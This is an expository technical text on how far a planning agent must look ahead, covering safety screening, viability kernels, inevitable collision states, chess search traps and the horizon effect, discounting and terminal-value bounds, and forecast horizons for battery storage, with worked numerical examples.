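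A horizon of 4 seconds removes all but 2.5 centimetres of the blind zone. Removing the rest takes one more tick, because the action the agent is judging uses up a tick before the braking starts. At 30 m/s the car needs 6 seconds and 90 metres to stop, so a horizon of 4 seconds again leaves a blind zone of 10 metres. The designer therefore has to set τ by the highest speed the car can reach. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) derives the same stopping time and distance for a robot on a line, and accepts the stopping time as a safe horizon when nothing else moves. The system's own time scale sets the minimum horizon here, as the pole's swing time does in causal entropic forces.

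How far ahead an agent must look depends on the vehicle and on which losses the designer counts as death. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester suggest 5 to 10 seconds for a Formula 1 driver. A car braking at 40 m/s² from 90 m/s stops in 2.25 seconds, so that is more than enough time to avoid hitting a wall. It is far too short to avoid running out of fuel. If a driver starts with too little in a race that forbids refuelling, stopping may become unavoidable an hour before it happens. They also say that a spaceship bound for Andromeda has to foresee "some years". Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so even near the speed of light, a few years cover about a millionth of the trip.

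Screening also stops being useful once a crash is unavoidable. At 35 metres, an agent with a long enough horizon rules out every action, and a flag that is either 1 or 0 gives it no reason to prefer one crash to another. Yet full braking would reduce the impact speed from 20 m/s to about 7 m/s. The agent needs a second rule for these cases, such as minimising the damage.

Sampling adds an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the wall is 44 metres away, so full braking stops the car with 4 metres to spare, and each walker chooses at random every half second between full braking and coasting. Only six of the 256 possible sequences over 4 seconds avoid the wall. Thirty independent walkers miss all six about 49 per cent of the time, and an agent that screens actions using this sample then concludes that braking cannot prevent a crash. Cloning helps only partly, because no walker hits the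 wall in the first two seconds, and by then many of the remaining walkers are going too fast to stop.

### A finite number of states

For a deterministic system with n non-dead states, a horizon of n ticks is always enough to tell whether an action is fatal. Suppose some path begins with action a and survives n ticks. Counting the start, it passes through n + 1 states, but only n are available, so at least one occurs twice. The actions between the two occurrences return the system to the same state, so the agent can repeat them for ever without dying. Any action that passes an n-tick screen therefore begins at least one path that survives for ever, and any action that fails it is fatal.

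A shorter horizon can fail. Suppose the agent is in a room where it can wait as long as it likes, and a one-way corridor of n − 1 cells leads from the room to a pit. If the agent steps into the corridor, it reaches the last cell at tick n − 1 and falls at tick n. With four cells, n is 5. If the agent looks only four ticks ahead, it predicts that it will be alive in the last cell and judges the step safe. It has to look five ticks ahead to predict the fall and rule out the step.

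As with composing slices, the state description has to be complete. If a gate closes at a certain time, the state has to include the time, so being in the same place at two different times doesn't count as repeating a state.

In practice, n is usually far too large to use as a horizon. The Atari 2600's 128 bytes of working memory, for example, can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents. An agent only needs to look ahead as far as the longest time it could survive once its death is unavoidable, which can be much shorter. The car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, but at 20 m/s a horizon of 4 seconds is enough.

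Trying longer and longer horizons from one starting state is a poor way to find this figure. With a corridor of 99 cells, the screen gives the same answer for every horizon from 1 to 99 ticks and a different one at 100. Working backwards from death over all the states is reliable. Start with the set V₀ of all non-dead states and trim it in rounds:

V_{k+1} = the states in V_k from which some action leads to a state in V_k

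The set V_k contains exactly the states from which the agent can survive k ticks. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) points out that once a round removes nothing, no later round can remove anything, and the agent can survive forever from every remaining state. With n states, this happens after at most n rounds. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a version that trims pairs of states and actions. It deletes each pair that leads out of the current set, then each state with no pairs left, and repeats. The remaining pairs form a complete table of the actions that an ideal screen would allow.

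### An unlimited number of states

With infinitely many states, there may be no single τ that works everywhere. Suppose an aeroplane is over the last airfield before an ocean it can't cross. It can land or fly on, and each tick of flight burns one unit of fuel. If it flies on with F units left, it crashes after F ticks. Whatever τ the designer picks, a plane with more than τ units of fuel passes the screen when it flies on, because the crash is beyond the horizon. Some horizon is long enough for any given amount of fuel, but if the amount is unlimited, no single horizon is long enough for every plane. If the tank's size is limited, a single τ can work, but it must be as long as the longest possible flight.

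A system with infinitely many states can still have a short horizon. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues study a fishery with a predator and its prey, whose quantities are measured on a continuous scale. The managers must keep both stocks above a minimum and deliver a minimum catch of each species in every period. Suppose that, with both stocks at their minimum, taking the minimum catches would not make either stock shrink. Under some further conditions on how fishing affects growth, the managers then need to look only one period ahead. If they can take the minimum catches once without pushing either stock below its minimum, they can keep meeting both requirements forever. The proof uses a crude policy of fishing both stocks down to exactly the minimum and holding them there.

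### Inevitable collision states

The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gives that name to doomed states, from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles, and moving obstacles make the horizon harder to choose.

If an object approaches the robot at speed u, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away at speed u. Fraichard shows that this takes a distance of (v + u)²/2a. For the car at 20 m/s and an object coming the other way at 10 m/s, that is 90 metres and 6 seconds, compared with 40 metres and 4 seconds for the wall. If the car can't reverse as fast as the object approaches, they will eventually collide, but that may take a long time. Suppose the car can reverse at up to 10 m/s, the object moves at 11 m/s, and they are 100 metres apart once the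 car has reached its top speed. The gap then closes at 1 m/s, so they collide after 100 seconds. With a smaller difference in speed, it could take hours.

Fraichard concludes that, in general, a robot must reason over an infinite horizon, or at least until it reaches a goal that is itself safe. He finds that no method behind several robots that had worked in public guarantees safety among moving objects. These robots included museum guides and a wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm station in Germany. Some of the methods treated people as stationary. The wheelchair's method predicted people's movements but ignored collisions beyond a fixed time. The robots still worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that people were avoiding the robots, and that a crowd of blind visitors might have fared worse. He does not test this, but if people were avoiding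 the robots, the good record is only weak evidence that the robots looked far enough ahead.

A state has *τ-safety* if the robot can go τ seconds without a collision. Screening checks this property, but it doesn't guarantee safety, as Bekris notes in his survey of the field, *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid an eventual crash, however long it can keep turning corners. The doomed region then includes the whole cave and the part of the sky from which the plane can't avoid entering it.

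LaValle contrasts this with a car that can't reverse and is in a dead-end alley. The car can stop, so it isn't in an inevitable collision state, but it will never leave the alley. Screening misses this loss however large τ is, unless the designer marks such states as dead. To do that, the designer must know which states have no way out, and finding them also requires looking ahead.

### Viability kernels

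The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory*, which studies systems that have to stay within given limits. The theory's central concept, the *viability kernel*, is the set of states from which at least one path stays within the limits for ever. If the limits exclude the dead states, the kernel contains every state that is neither dead nor doomed, and the trimming procedure above can compute it.

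*Viability Theory* (Aubin et al., 2011) distinguishes the viability kernel from the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which all paths stay within the limits for ever. On the number line with a deadly edge below 0, the viability kernel contains every position from 0 upwards, since the piece can always step right. The invariance kernel is empty, because a piece that keeps stepping left eventually falls off the edge, wherever it starts. An agent on this line can therefore survive from any position in the viability kernel, but only if it chooses its actions well.

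*A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) calls exact computation of the kernel extremely difficult if not impossible for a general continuous system. The usual method puts a grid over the state space and trims the grid points, but a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a standard version, by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, which approaches the kernel from outside as the grid gets finer. At any finite resolution, the result generally includes some points outside the kernel. An agent that relies on it can enter a doomed state believing it is safe, so a safety system needs an approximation from inside.

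### When chance or an opponent chooses part of the path

So far, one surviving path has been enough because the agent could choose to follow it. It may not be enough when the path also depends on something the agent doesn't control. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and the agent doesn't know whether the road is dry or wet. The car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 40 metres if the road is dry, but if it's wet, the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 metres. The cone contains a path on which the car stops safely, but that path requires a dry road, which the agent can't choose.

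*Worst-case reachability* handles this by treating the agent's choices and the other influences differently. Let w stand for whatever the agent doesn't control, such as the weather or an opponent's move. The set of safe states then shrinks according to a stricter rule:

S_{k+1} = the states in S_k with some action a such that, for every possible w, the next state is in S_k

When there is an opponent, an action is ruled out if any reply to it is bad, whereas in ordinary screening one good path was enough to keep it. The earlier argument about repeated states no longer works, because the opponent might not repeat its part of the loop. The trimming argument still works, because each round removes at least one state until no more can be removed, so n ticks are again enough.

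The result can depend on whether the agent or its opponent chooses first. If the opponent locks one of two exits, an agent that sees which one is locked can always leave by the other, but if the agent must choose first, neither exit is guaranteed to be open. The *discriminating kernel*, the worst-case counterpart of the viability kernel, assumes that the agent knows the opponent's current move before choosing its own, so it can be too optimistic for an agent without that knowledge.

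Worst-case rules can also forbid every action. If each tick carries a 0.1 per cent risk of death whatever the agent does, no state is permanently safe, although the chance of surviving is 98.5 per cent over 15 ticks and about 37 per cent over 1,000. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* describes the same problem for robots moving among people. A robot that avoids every possible inevitable collision has to stop and wait too often, so the paper's method estimates the probability of a collision and lets the robot proceed if it is acceptably low. Another compromise also gives up permanent safety so that the robot can move, and guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

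### Search traps in chess

Chess is a good test of these ideas because its rules are a perfect model and the opponent makes half the moves. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a *level-k search trap* as a position in which a player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win within k further moves. In the paper's experiments, k counts the moves of both sides. At level 3, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent then wins whatever the reply was.

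They first measured how common it is to be one bad move away from a trap. They took 200 games between grandmasters and 200 artificial games in which each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise chosen by GNU Chess. In each game, they searched the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 moves, counting both sides, for traps of levels 1, 3 and 5. In the artificial games they also searched for level 7 traps after 15 and 31 moves. After 47 moves, about 12 per cent of the grandmaster positions and up to 15 per cent of the artificial ones had at least one move that led into a trap.

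They then compared two ways of finding the traps. *Minimax* examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and assumes that each side plays its best move, so it applies the worst-case rule directly. It detects a level-k trap by searching k + 1 moves deep. They let UCT, the tree search that favours moves with good averages, examine the same number of positions. UCT scores a certain win as 1 and a certain loss as −1, so the move into a trap should score close to −1.

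| Trap level | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

For levels 5 and 7, UCT could hardly distinguish a lost position from its preferred move, possibly because it rarely tried the losing move. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore started the search inside the trap, which forced UCT to search that position. It then quickly detected the level-3 trap. For levels 5 and 7, the score stayed above −0.15 even after UCT had searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, except in some level-7 runs that found the win.

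UCT searched deep enough in these tests to find the opponent's forced win, but missed it because it covered the nearer moves too thinly. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70 per cent of its time on positions more than five moves deep. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95 per cent on positions more than seven moves deep, some as deep as 20. If each side has 30 legal moves and only one of the opponent's moves wins at each turn, random play follows a three-move win once in 900 games and a five-move win once in 27,000. UCT's averages therefore come almost entirely from games in which the opponent blunders.

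But avoiding traps is only part of playing well. In a later paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) removed minimax's chess knowledge, so that it recognised wins and losses within its search depth but judged every other position by the result of one random game. When the two programs examined similar numbers of positions, UCT scored 74 per cent against a two-move minimax search and 96 per cent against a six-move one. When both used the evaluation from GNU Chess, minimax had the advantage, and UCT needed 50,000 rounds per move to match a two-move minimax search. The paper also looks for *soft traps*, after which the opponent can force a large advantage but not necessarily a win. In 52 per cent of 50 grandmaster games, an eight-move search and a two-move search valued the best move very differently in at least one position.

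These results concern tree search with random play or a hand-written evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaZero later beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, using a tree search guided by a neural network. A sampling search can therefore play excellent chess if it has learned which moves are worth examining.

### Ending every plan in a safe state

An agent can avoid a long horizon by requiring each plan to end in a *safe terminal set*, a set of non-dead states in which the agent always has an action that keeps it inside the set. If a plan reaches the set by τ without passing through a dead state, the agent can survive forever and doesn't need to simulate past τ. If an opponent or bad weather can also affect the state, the action must keep the agent inside the set for every possible opponent move or weather condition.

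For the car, the simplest safe set consists of all the states in which it has stopped before the wall. This set is very easy to find, but it restricts an agent with a short horizon. A car with τ = 2 seconds can stop within its horizon only from 10 m/s or less, so it has to drive at no more than about 10 m/s even when the wall is a kilometre away. An agent that knows more of the viability kernel in advance has to simulate less. For example, if it knows that every state with more than v²/2a metres to the wall is safe, it can drive at 20 m/s and look only one tick ahead to check that its next state is still in this larger safe set.

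When the full kernel is too hard to compute, the designer can choose a few emergency manoeuvres and call a state safe if at least one of them works from there. Bekris lists braking for ground robots, flying in circles for aeroplanes, and matching the velocity of a moving obstacle. Every state that passes this test is safe if the model is right and the test covers the whole future of the manoeuvre. Braking and circling make that future easier to check because they confine the robot to a small area. However, the test rejects some safe states, such as one in which the robot can't brake in time but could swerve.

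Bekris explains that limiting the search for an escape route is harmless in this scheme. If the agent finds no route to a safe state within τ, it treats its present state as unsafe and turns back too early. A finite horizon therefore makes the agent too cautious, rather than too bold as in ordinary screening.

Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, applied the idea to miniature race cars. The original planner generated every route made of a fixed number of short segments, discarded those that left the track, and chose the one that went furthest along it. The chosen route often ended in a state from which the car could no longer stay on the track. Before the race, Liniger and Lygeros computed the viability kernel, the set of states from which the car could stay on the track, and allowed only routes that stayed in this set. Early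 results suggested that this also made planning about ten times faster, because the planner discarded bad routes sooner, and that it could use the time saved to plan more segments ahead. The number of routes still grew exponentially with the number of segments.

To guard against errors from a coarse grid, they also treated the rounding error as an opponent that tries to push the car out of the safe set, and computed a discriminating kernel against it. The resulting set lies inside the true kernel and includes each safe grid point and the space around it. With this set, the cars drove more safely but took slightly longer per lap, both in simulations and on the real track.

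This knowledge requires a large computation before the race, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Liniger and Lygeros kept it manageable by planning with a simplified car model with four state variables instead of six. The guarantee for the planned routes also assumes that the model matches the car. The kernel is specific to one track, so the agent needs a new one if someone moves a barrier. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* extends the method to moving obstacles but achieves permanent safety in only two special cases.

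Learning a safe set from examples avoids the grid, but the horizon can still be too short. In one method that Bekris describes, a program collects long random trajectories and labels a state safe if the robot avoids collisions for long enough after reaching it. The resulting classifier is very fast, but "long enough" is still a finite time. If the training runs stop after 2 seconds, the program can label the car 35 metres from the wall as safe, and the agent will repeat that mistake because it uses the classifier instead of simulating.

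## How the time horizon changes which action looks best

Once an agent has ruled out the fatal actions, it still has to choose among the others. That choice can depend on τ even if the model is perfect and the agent examines the whole cone.

### Two prizes on the number line

Suppose the piece starts at 0 and earns a reward each time it enters a position. The reward is 3 at −2, 100 at 5 and 1 anywhere else. The table gives each first move two scores. The first is the largest total reward on any path that begins with that move. The second is the largest single reward the piece can reach on the final slice after that move.

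| Time horizon | Best sum, left first | Best sum, right first | Choice by sum | Best final reward, left first | Best final reward, right first | Choice by final slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 1 | 1 | Tie | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2 ticks | 4 | 2 | Left | 3 | 1 | Left |
| 3 ticks | 5 | 3 | Left | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 ticks | 8 | 6 | Left | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 5 ticks | 9 | 104 | Right | 1 | 100 | Right |
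| 6 ticks | 12 | 105 | Right | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 7 ticks | 106 | 205 | Right | 100 | 100 | Tie |

Judged by sums, the small prize decides the matter for horizons of two to four ticks, because a piece that starts left reaches it sooner. At five ticks the cone includes the straight path to 5, and the choice switches. Until then the size of the large prize makes no difference. A reward of a million at 5 would leave the scores for the first four horizons exactly as they are, whereas at τ = 5 any reward above 5 is enough to make right the better move. (This assumes the best later moves. If the agent assumes random ones, only one in 16 of the paths that start right reaches 5 on the fifth tick, and the reward there has to exceed 25.)

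An agent with τ = 4 still misses the large prize if it plans again after every tick. It steps to −1, then to −2, and then moves back and forth between −2 and the neighbouring positions, earning an average of 2 per tick. Over 100 ticks it collects 200, while an agent with τ = 5 collects 4,852. Increasing τ to 5 after the first move wouldn't help, because the agent is then at −1, six steps from the large prize. Each step towards the small prize increases the horizon the agent needs to find the large one.

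The final-slice score does worse. It includes the large prize at τ = 5 but not at τ = 6, because after an even number of ticks the piece can only be at an even position. At τ = 7 the prize is on the slice again, but the piece can now reach it after either first move, so the two moves tie. The score does not reflect that a piece that starts right gets there two ticks earlier and has time to collect the prize twice.

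The piece in this example alternates between odd and even positions only because it cannot stand still. But any reward that is available only briefly, such as a ball that the agent must catch as it falls, can be missing from the final slice in the same way. The agent therefore has to count rewards in the bulk, either by adding them up along each path or by recording them in the state, as with the coin at position 2.

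Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester's first sketch of the algorithm and their "intelligent decision" both judge actions by the final slice alone, so both have this flaw. Fractal Monte Carlo partly avoids it because its walkers clone at every tick. Other walkers copy those that reach 5 on the fifth tick, and the copies keep the label "right" after moving on.

### Discounting as a soft horizon

Discounting, which sparse sampling also uses, reduces the weight of later rewards gradually (1, γ, γ² and so on), where a fixed horizon cuts them off. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first H ticks is worth at most

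γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ)

The whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), and the part beyond H is worth at most γ^H times that maximum. For γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, and half of it lies beyond tick 69. The fraction γ^H first falls below 1 per cent at 44 ticks for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

This gives a test of whether a horizon is long enough for a particular decision. Rewards are never negative here, so those after the horizon can only raise an action's score, and by no more than γ^H/(1 − γ). If one action leads all the others by more than that after H ticks, it is also the best action over an infinite horizon. A smaller lead doesn't guarantee this.

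Piunovskiy (2021) notes in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* that discounting is equivalent to a horizon of random length. Suppose rewards aren't discounted, but the world ends with probability 1 − γ after each tick. A reward t ticks away then counts only if the world survives t times, which has probability γ^t, the same factor that discounting applies. The world lasts 1/(1 − γ) ticks on average, or 100 ticks when γ = 0.99, and people often call this average the "effective horizon". But a simulation shouldn't stop there, because up to 37 per cent of the maximum value still lies beyond tick 100.

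Discounting can also make an agent pass up the large prize, even if it simulates everything. On the line with two prizes, an agent with an infinite horizon steps left if γ is below about 0.27. At γ = 0.25, the first reward of 100 counts for only about 0.39. Unlike a fixed horizon, discounting still lets a large enough prize change the decision, however far away it is. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat the discount factor as a planning horizon that a designer can shorten when the model is unreliable.

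A fixed cut-off is the right choice if the goal has a deadline. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) discusses systems that advise people how to overturn an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected loan application. Such a system typically uses a causal graph of Pearl's kind and assumes that the effect along every arrow is immediate. It might therefore recommend a degree to someone who wants a higher salary, when a training course would work years sooner. Beretta attaches a response time to each arrow and suggests choosing the easiest action whose effects arrive within a maximum time. As the limit gets shorter, fewer variables are worth acting on. Someone who has to move house within two months loses nothing by ignoring what happens to the application after that. Beretta's other version adds the delay, with an adjustable weight, to the difficulty of the action, which is more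 like discounting. For most planners, though, τ reflects the available computing time, and rewards that arrive after it still matter.

### Adding a terminal value

An agent can make up for a short horizon with a *terminal value*, an estimate of all the rewards that come after the last simulated state. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a rule in which the agent scores each path of H ticks by adding its discounted rewards to γ^H times the estimate for the final state. The agent then takes the first action of the path with the highest score.

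On the line with two prizes, a crude estimate is enough to make the agent step right. With τ = 4 and no discounting, the path straight to position 4 earns 4, and the best path to the left earns 8. The agent therefore steps right if it rates position 4 more than four points above every other position, even if its estimate is far from the true value of standing next to a reward of 100.

How much can a wrong estimate cost? Let V*(x) be the highest discounted total that any agent could collect from state x, and suppose that the estimate is wrong by at most ε in every state. The agent has a perfect model, searches the whole cone and plans again after every tick. The bound on its loss follows in four steps:

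1. **Each tick of planning shrinks the error.** The score of a plan is its immediate reward plus γ times the score of the rest. If the scores for the rest are wrong by at most δ, the new scores are wrong by at most γδ, and so is the highest of them. *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the technical name for this property, a γ-contraction. After H − 1 ticks the error is at most γ^(H−1) ε.
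2. **The first action needs one more tick.** The agent compares first actions by adding each one's immediate reward to γ times the score of the best plan for the remaining H − 1 ticks. These totals are wrong by at most γ^H ε.
3. **One decision loses at most 2γ^H ε.** In the worst case, the agent overrates a poor action by γ^H ε and underrates the best one by the same amount.
4. **The agent may repeat the mistake at every tick.** The losses add up to at most 2γ^H ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

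With H = 1 this becomes 2γε/(1 − γ), the standard bound for looking one tick ahead, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) also uses.

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the bound is 2,000 × 0.99^H. An agent can collect at most 100, so it can't lose more than that, and the bound is uninformative until it falls below 100, which first happens at H = 299. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the agent must look 757 ticks ahead. A better estimate can replace much of this look-ahead. Dividing ε by ten shortens it by about 229 ticks.

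Leaving out the terminal value is equivalent to giving every final state the same value, because adding a constant to every path doesn't change the choice. If the true values lie between 0 and 100, a constant guess of 50 is off by at most 50. With ε = 50, the bound is uninformative until H reaches 459.

These are worst cases, and an agent can choose perfectly at a far shorter horizon, as in the example with the crude estimate for position 4. The guarantee is weak because it has to hold even if the estimate is wrong in the most harmful way at every state the agent visits.

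*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound that also covers errors in the model and the search. If the model and search are perfect, the bound reduces to 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H), which is much smaller for long horizons. The denominator is right for an agent that carries out all H actions before planning again, because it makes a new decision only every H ticks. The smaller bound can fail for an agent that plans again at every tick.

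Suppose a cart can wait at a platform, which gives no reward, or leave for a depot, which gives a reward of 0.9 on every tick from then on. The trip takes two ticks through a tunnel. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 9 at the depot, 8.1 in the tunnel and 7.29 at the platform. The agent's estimates are 8.5, 8.6 and 7.79, so ε is 0.5. Looking two ticks ahead, it scores leaving now at 0.81 × 8.5 ≈ 6.89 and waiting one tick before leaving at 0.81 × 8.6 ≈ 6.97, so it waits. The comparison is the same on every later tick, so it never leaves and loses the full 7.29. This loss is within the bound derived above, which is 8.1, but exceeds the smaller one, which is about 4.26. An agent that carried out its whole plan would leave on the second tick and lose only 0.73.

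### The horizon effect in chess

In chess programs, the terminal value is the *static evaluation*, a score for the last position in each line of play, based on the pieces left and where they stand. A program that stops at a fixed depth and relies on this score can make errors that Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, called the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through several examples.

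In one chess example, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side). ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which retells the example, says that any human player can see that the bishop is lost. The program first considers retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn to trap it, White makes some other move, and the evaluation correctly shows that the bishop will be lost.

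The program then finds a line that looks better. White pushes a pawn that threatens a knight, Black captures the pawn, and only then does White retreat the bishop. That uses up the three half-moves, so Black's trapping move lies just beyond the horizon and the bishop appears safe, with only a pawn lost. On the next turn the threat is within the horizon again, and Berliner expects the program to give up a rook for a bishop to push it back out. He reports seeing programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

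Berliner calls this the *negative* horizon effect. The *positive* horizon effect makes a program take a gain too early because a better version lies beyond its search depth. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion. A program that searches three half-moves ahead pushes the pawn at once, which forces Black to give up a knight to stop it. If White had first made two quiet bishop moves, Black could not have stopped the pawn even by giving up the knight. This is the same mistake as settling for the 3 at −2, whereas in the negative effect the program gives something up to push a loss beyond its search depth.

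A longer search doesn't necessarily remove the negative effect. Suppose an agent faces a loss of 10 three ticks from now and can pay 2 on any tick to postpone it by one tick. With τ = 3, a single payment moves the loss past the horizon, so the agent pays. On the next tick it faces the same choice and pays again. After six payments it has spent 12, and the loss is still to come. With τ = 6, the agent needs four payments to move the loss past the horizon. These cost 8, so it still prefers to pay. Moving the loss past the horizon costs more than accepting it only when τ is at least 8.

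The usual remedy is *quiescence search*. When the program reaches its depth limit in an unsettled position, it keeps searching, usually through captures only, until it reaches a settled position it can evaluate. In the bound above, ε is the largest error in any state, and quiescence search keeps the program from stopping where the error is likely to be large. This resembles ending every plan in a safe set, except that the final state has to be easy to evaluate instead of safe.

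The result depends on what the program treats as unsettled. The program in the bishop example already had a quiescence search, but it ignored Black's trapping move because that was a pawn move that captured nothing. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of the 1960s extended each newly found best line by two more half-moves to check whether its advantage lasted. This exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but not those that take two or more. Berliner proposed using the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search, or storing a description of each threat the program finds and checking for it wherever a line ends.

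His own program, CAPS-II, considered only a few moves in each position and regularly searched ten half-moves deep, compared with five for the best programs of the time. It solved many tactical problems but played poor chess overall. In 1992, the computer scientist Tony Marsland, quoted on Chessprogramming Wiki, still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs. The wiki also lists a more targeted remedy, *check extensions*, which search further when a king is in check.

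### When later data cannot change the first action

A planner needs only the first action of its plan to be right. In a finite model with discounting, a finite horizon can be long enough to guarantee this. Let Δ be the smallest gap in value between the best action and an inferior one in any state. By step 3 of the derivation, a planner can prefer an inferior action only if its value is within 2γ^H ε of the best action's. Once 2γ^H ε is less than Δ, every choice is optimal and the loss is zero. For γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and Δ = 0.1, this first happens at H = 528.

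Piunovskiy proves this result in a similar way and calls it the *turnpike theorem*. The terminal value affects only the last part of the plan, just as the exact address at the end of a long drive often doesn't change which motorway is the best way out of town. The theorem has limited practical use, because calculating Δ requires the true values, and an agent that knew those wouldn't need to plan. Without discounting, the errors don't necessarily shrink, so Piunovskiy needs a further condition on the model. One version requires some state that the system has a chance of occupying after a fixed number of ticks, wherever it starts and whatever the agent does. The piece on the number line doesn't meet this condition, because its starting position determines whether its position is odd or even at each tick.

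Ties cause a different problem. Suppose γ is ½, action A gives rewards of ⅓, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and action B gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Over an infinite horizon, both are worth ⅔. After one tick A leads by 0.333 to 0, after two B leads by 0.5 to 0.333, and after three A leads by 0.583 to 0.5. The two actions keep alternating in the lead. Either choice is fine, but an agent that extends its horizon until the answer stops changing will never act.

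Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of running systems such as factories and warehouses, asked how far ahead a manager has to forecast. *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem* defines a *planning horizon* as the shortest interval that is enough to determine the optimal current decisions. In its model of a factory, these horizons depend on bottlenecks, which arise because stock can't fall below zero or exceed the warehouse's capacity. If the best plan empties the warehouse in June whatever happens afterwards, demand in July doesn't affect how much the factory should make in May.

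*Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons* (Bean and Smith, 1984) covers a much wider class of discounted problems. It assumes that each decision has finitely many options and that costs eventually grow no faster than some exponential. Under these assumptions, some finite version of the problem always has a first decision that agrees with an optimal plan for the infinite one. A manager can't use this result alone to decide when to stop forecasting, because another finite version might give a different answer. To guarantee a true planning horizon, Bean and Smith also assume that the optimal infinite plan eventually repeats in a cycle. For almost all interest rates, the optimal plan is then unique, which rules out ties like the one between A and B, and a planning horizon exists.

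Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, give a practical test of whether a planning horizon is long enough for batteries and other energy stores that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The operator solves the planning problem twice, once forcing the store to end the horizon as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount of energy in the store at the end of the period the operator is committing to, the horizon is long enough, and the paper calls it a "forecast horizon". If no pair of optimal solutions agrees on that amount, the horizon is too short. The test works because later prices can affect the current decision only through the amount of energy worth keeping, and the two solutions cover the extremes.

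Suppose a full battery holds one unit, can charge or discharge completely in an hour, and wastes no energy. The price is 5 now. If the operator knows only this price, they must sell to end empty and keep the unit to end full, so the two solutions disagree. If the operator also knows that the price will be 2 in the next hour, selling now is best in both cases, whatever the later prices are, because the battery can refill at 2 first.

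Sometimes no horizon is long enough to settle which action is best. Suppose a battery loses 19 per cent of its energy over a full cycle, the price is 10 now, and every later price is 9. Replacing each unit sold would cost 9/0.81, or about 11.1, so an operator who must end with a full battery keeps the energy, while one who must end with an empty battery sells it now. Extending the horizon with more hours at the same price never makes the two choices agree. A future price above 10 would justify waiting, and one below 8.1 would justify selling now and buying back.

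Prat and colleagues applied the test to four simulated stores, using Danish electricity prices from September to December 2024 and committing to 24 hours of decisions at a time. Operators usually plan 48 hours ahead, which was often too short for stores that can empty in 9 hours and always too short for those that need 45. The horizon needed varied widely from day to day, with a maximum of 410 hours, or about 17 days. These calculations assume future prices are known. In practice they aren't, so an operator can't expect the same result from planning 17 days ahead. If the two solutions disagree, the gap between them still limits how much the current decision can cost, provided future prices stay within known limits and later decisions are optimal.

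## When looking further makes the choice worse

On the line with two prizes, an agent that looked five ticks ahead did far better than one that looked four, but only because its model was correct. Suppose a wall between positions 4 and 5 blocks the piece from the reward of 100 at position 5, and the model leaves the wall out. If the piece steps into the wall, it stays at 4 and earns nothing on that tick. An agent with τ = 4 goes left to the small prize and collects 200 over 100 ticks, as before. An agent with τ = 5 walks to position 4, predicts a reward of 100 for one more step, and bumps into the wall on every remaining tick, collecting 4 in total.

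The model is wrong about a single move, and the shorter horizon helps only because it keeps that move out of the cone. A longer horizon includes more states that the model may be wrong about and gives small errors more time to grow.

### How errors grow along a path

If a model predicts each tick correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole path of 15 ticks correctly with probability 0.99¹⁵, or 86 per cent, and a path of 100 ticks with probability 37 per cent. Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a model that omits a wall makes the same error every time the agent reaches that wall, though its other predictions may all be correct.

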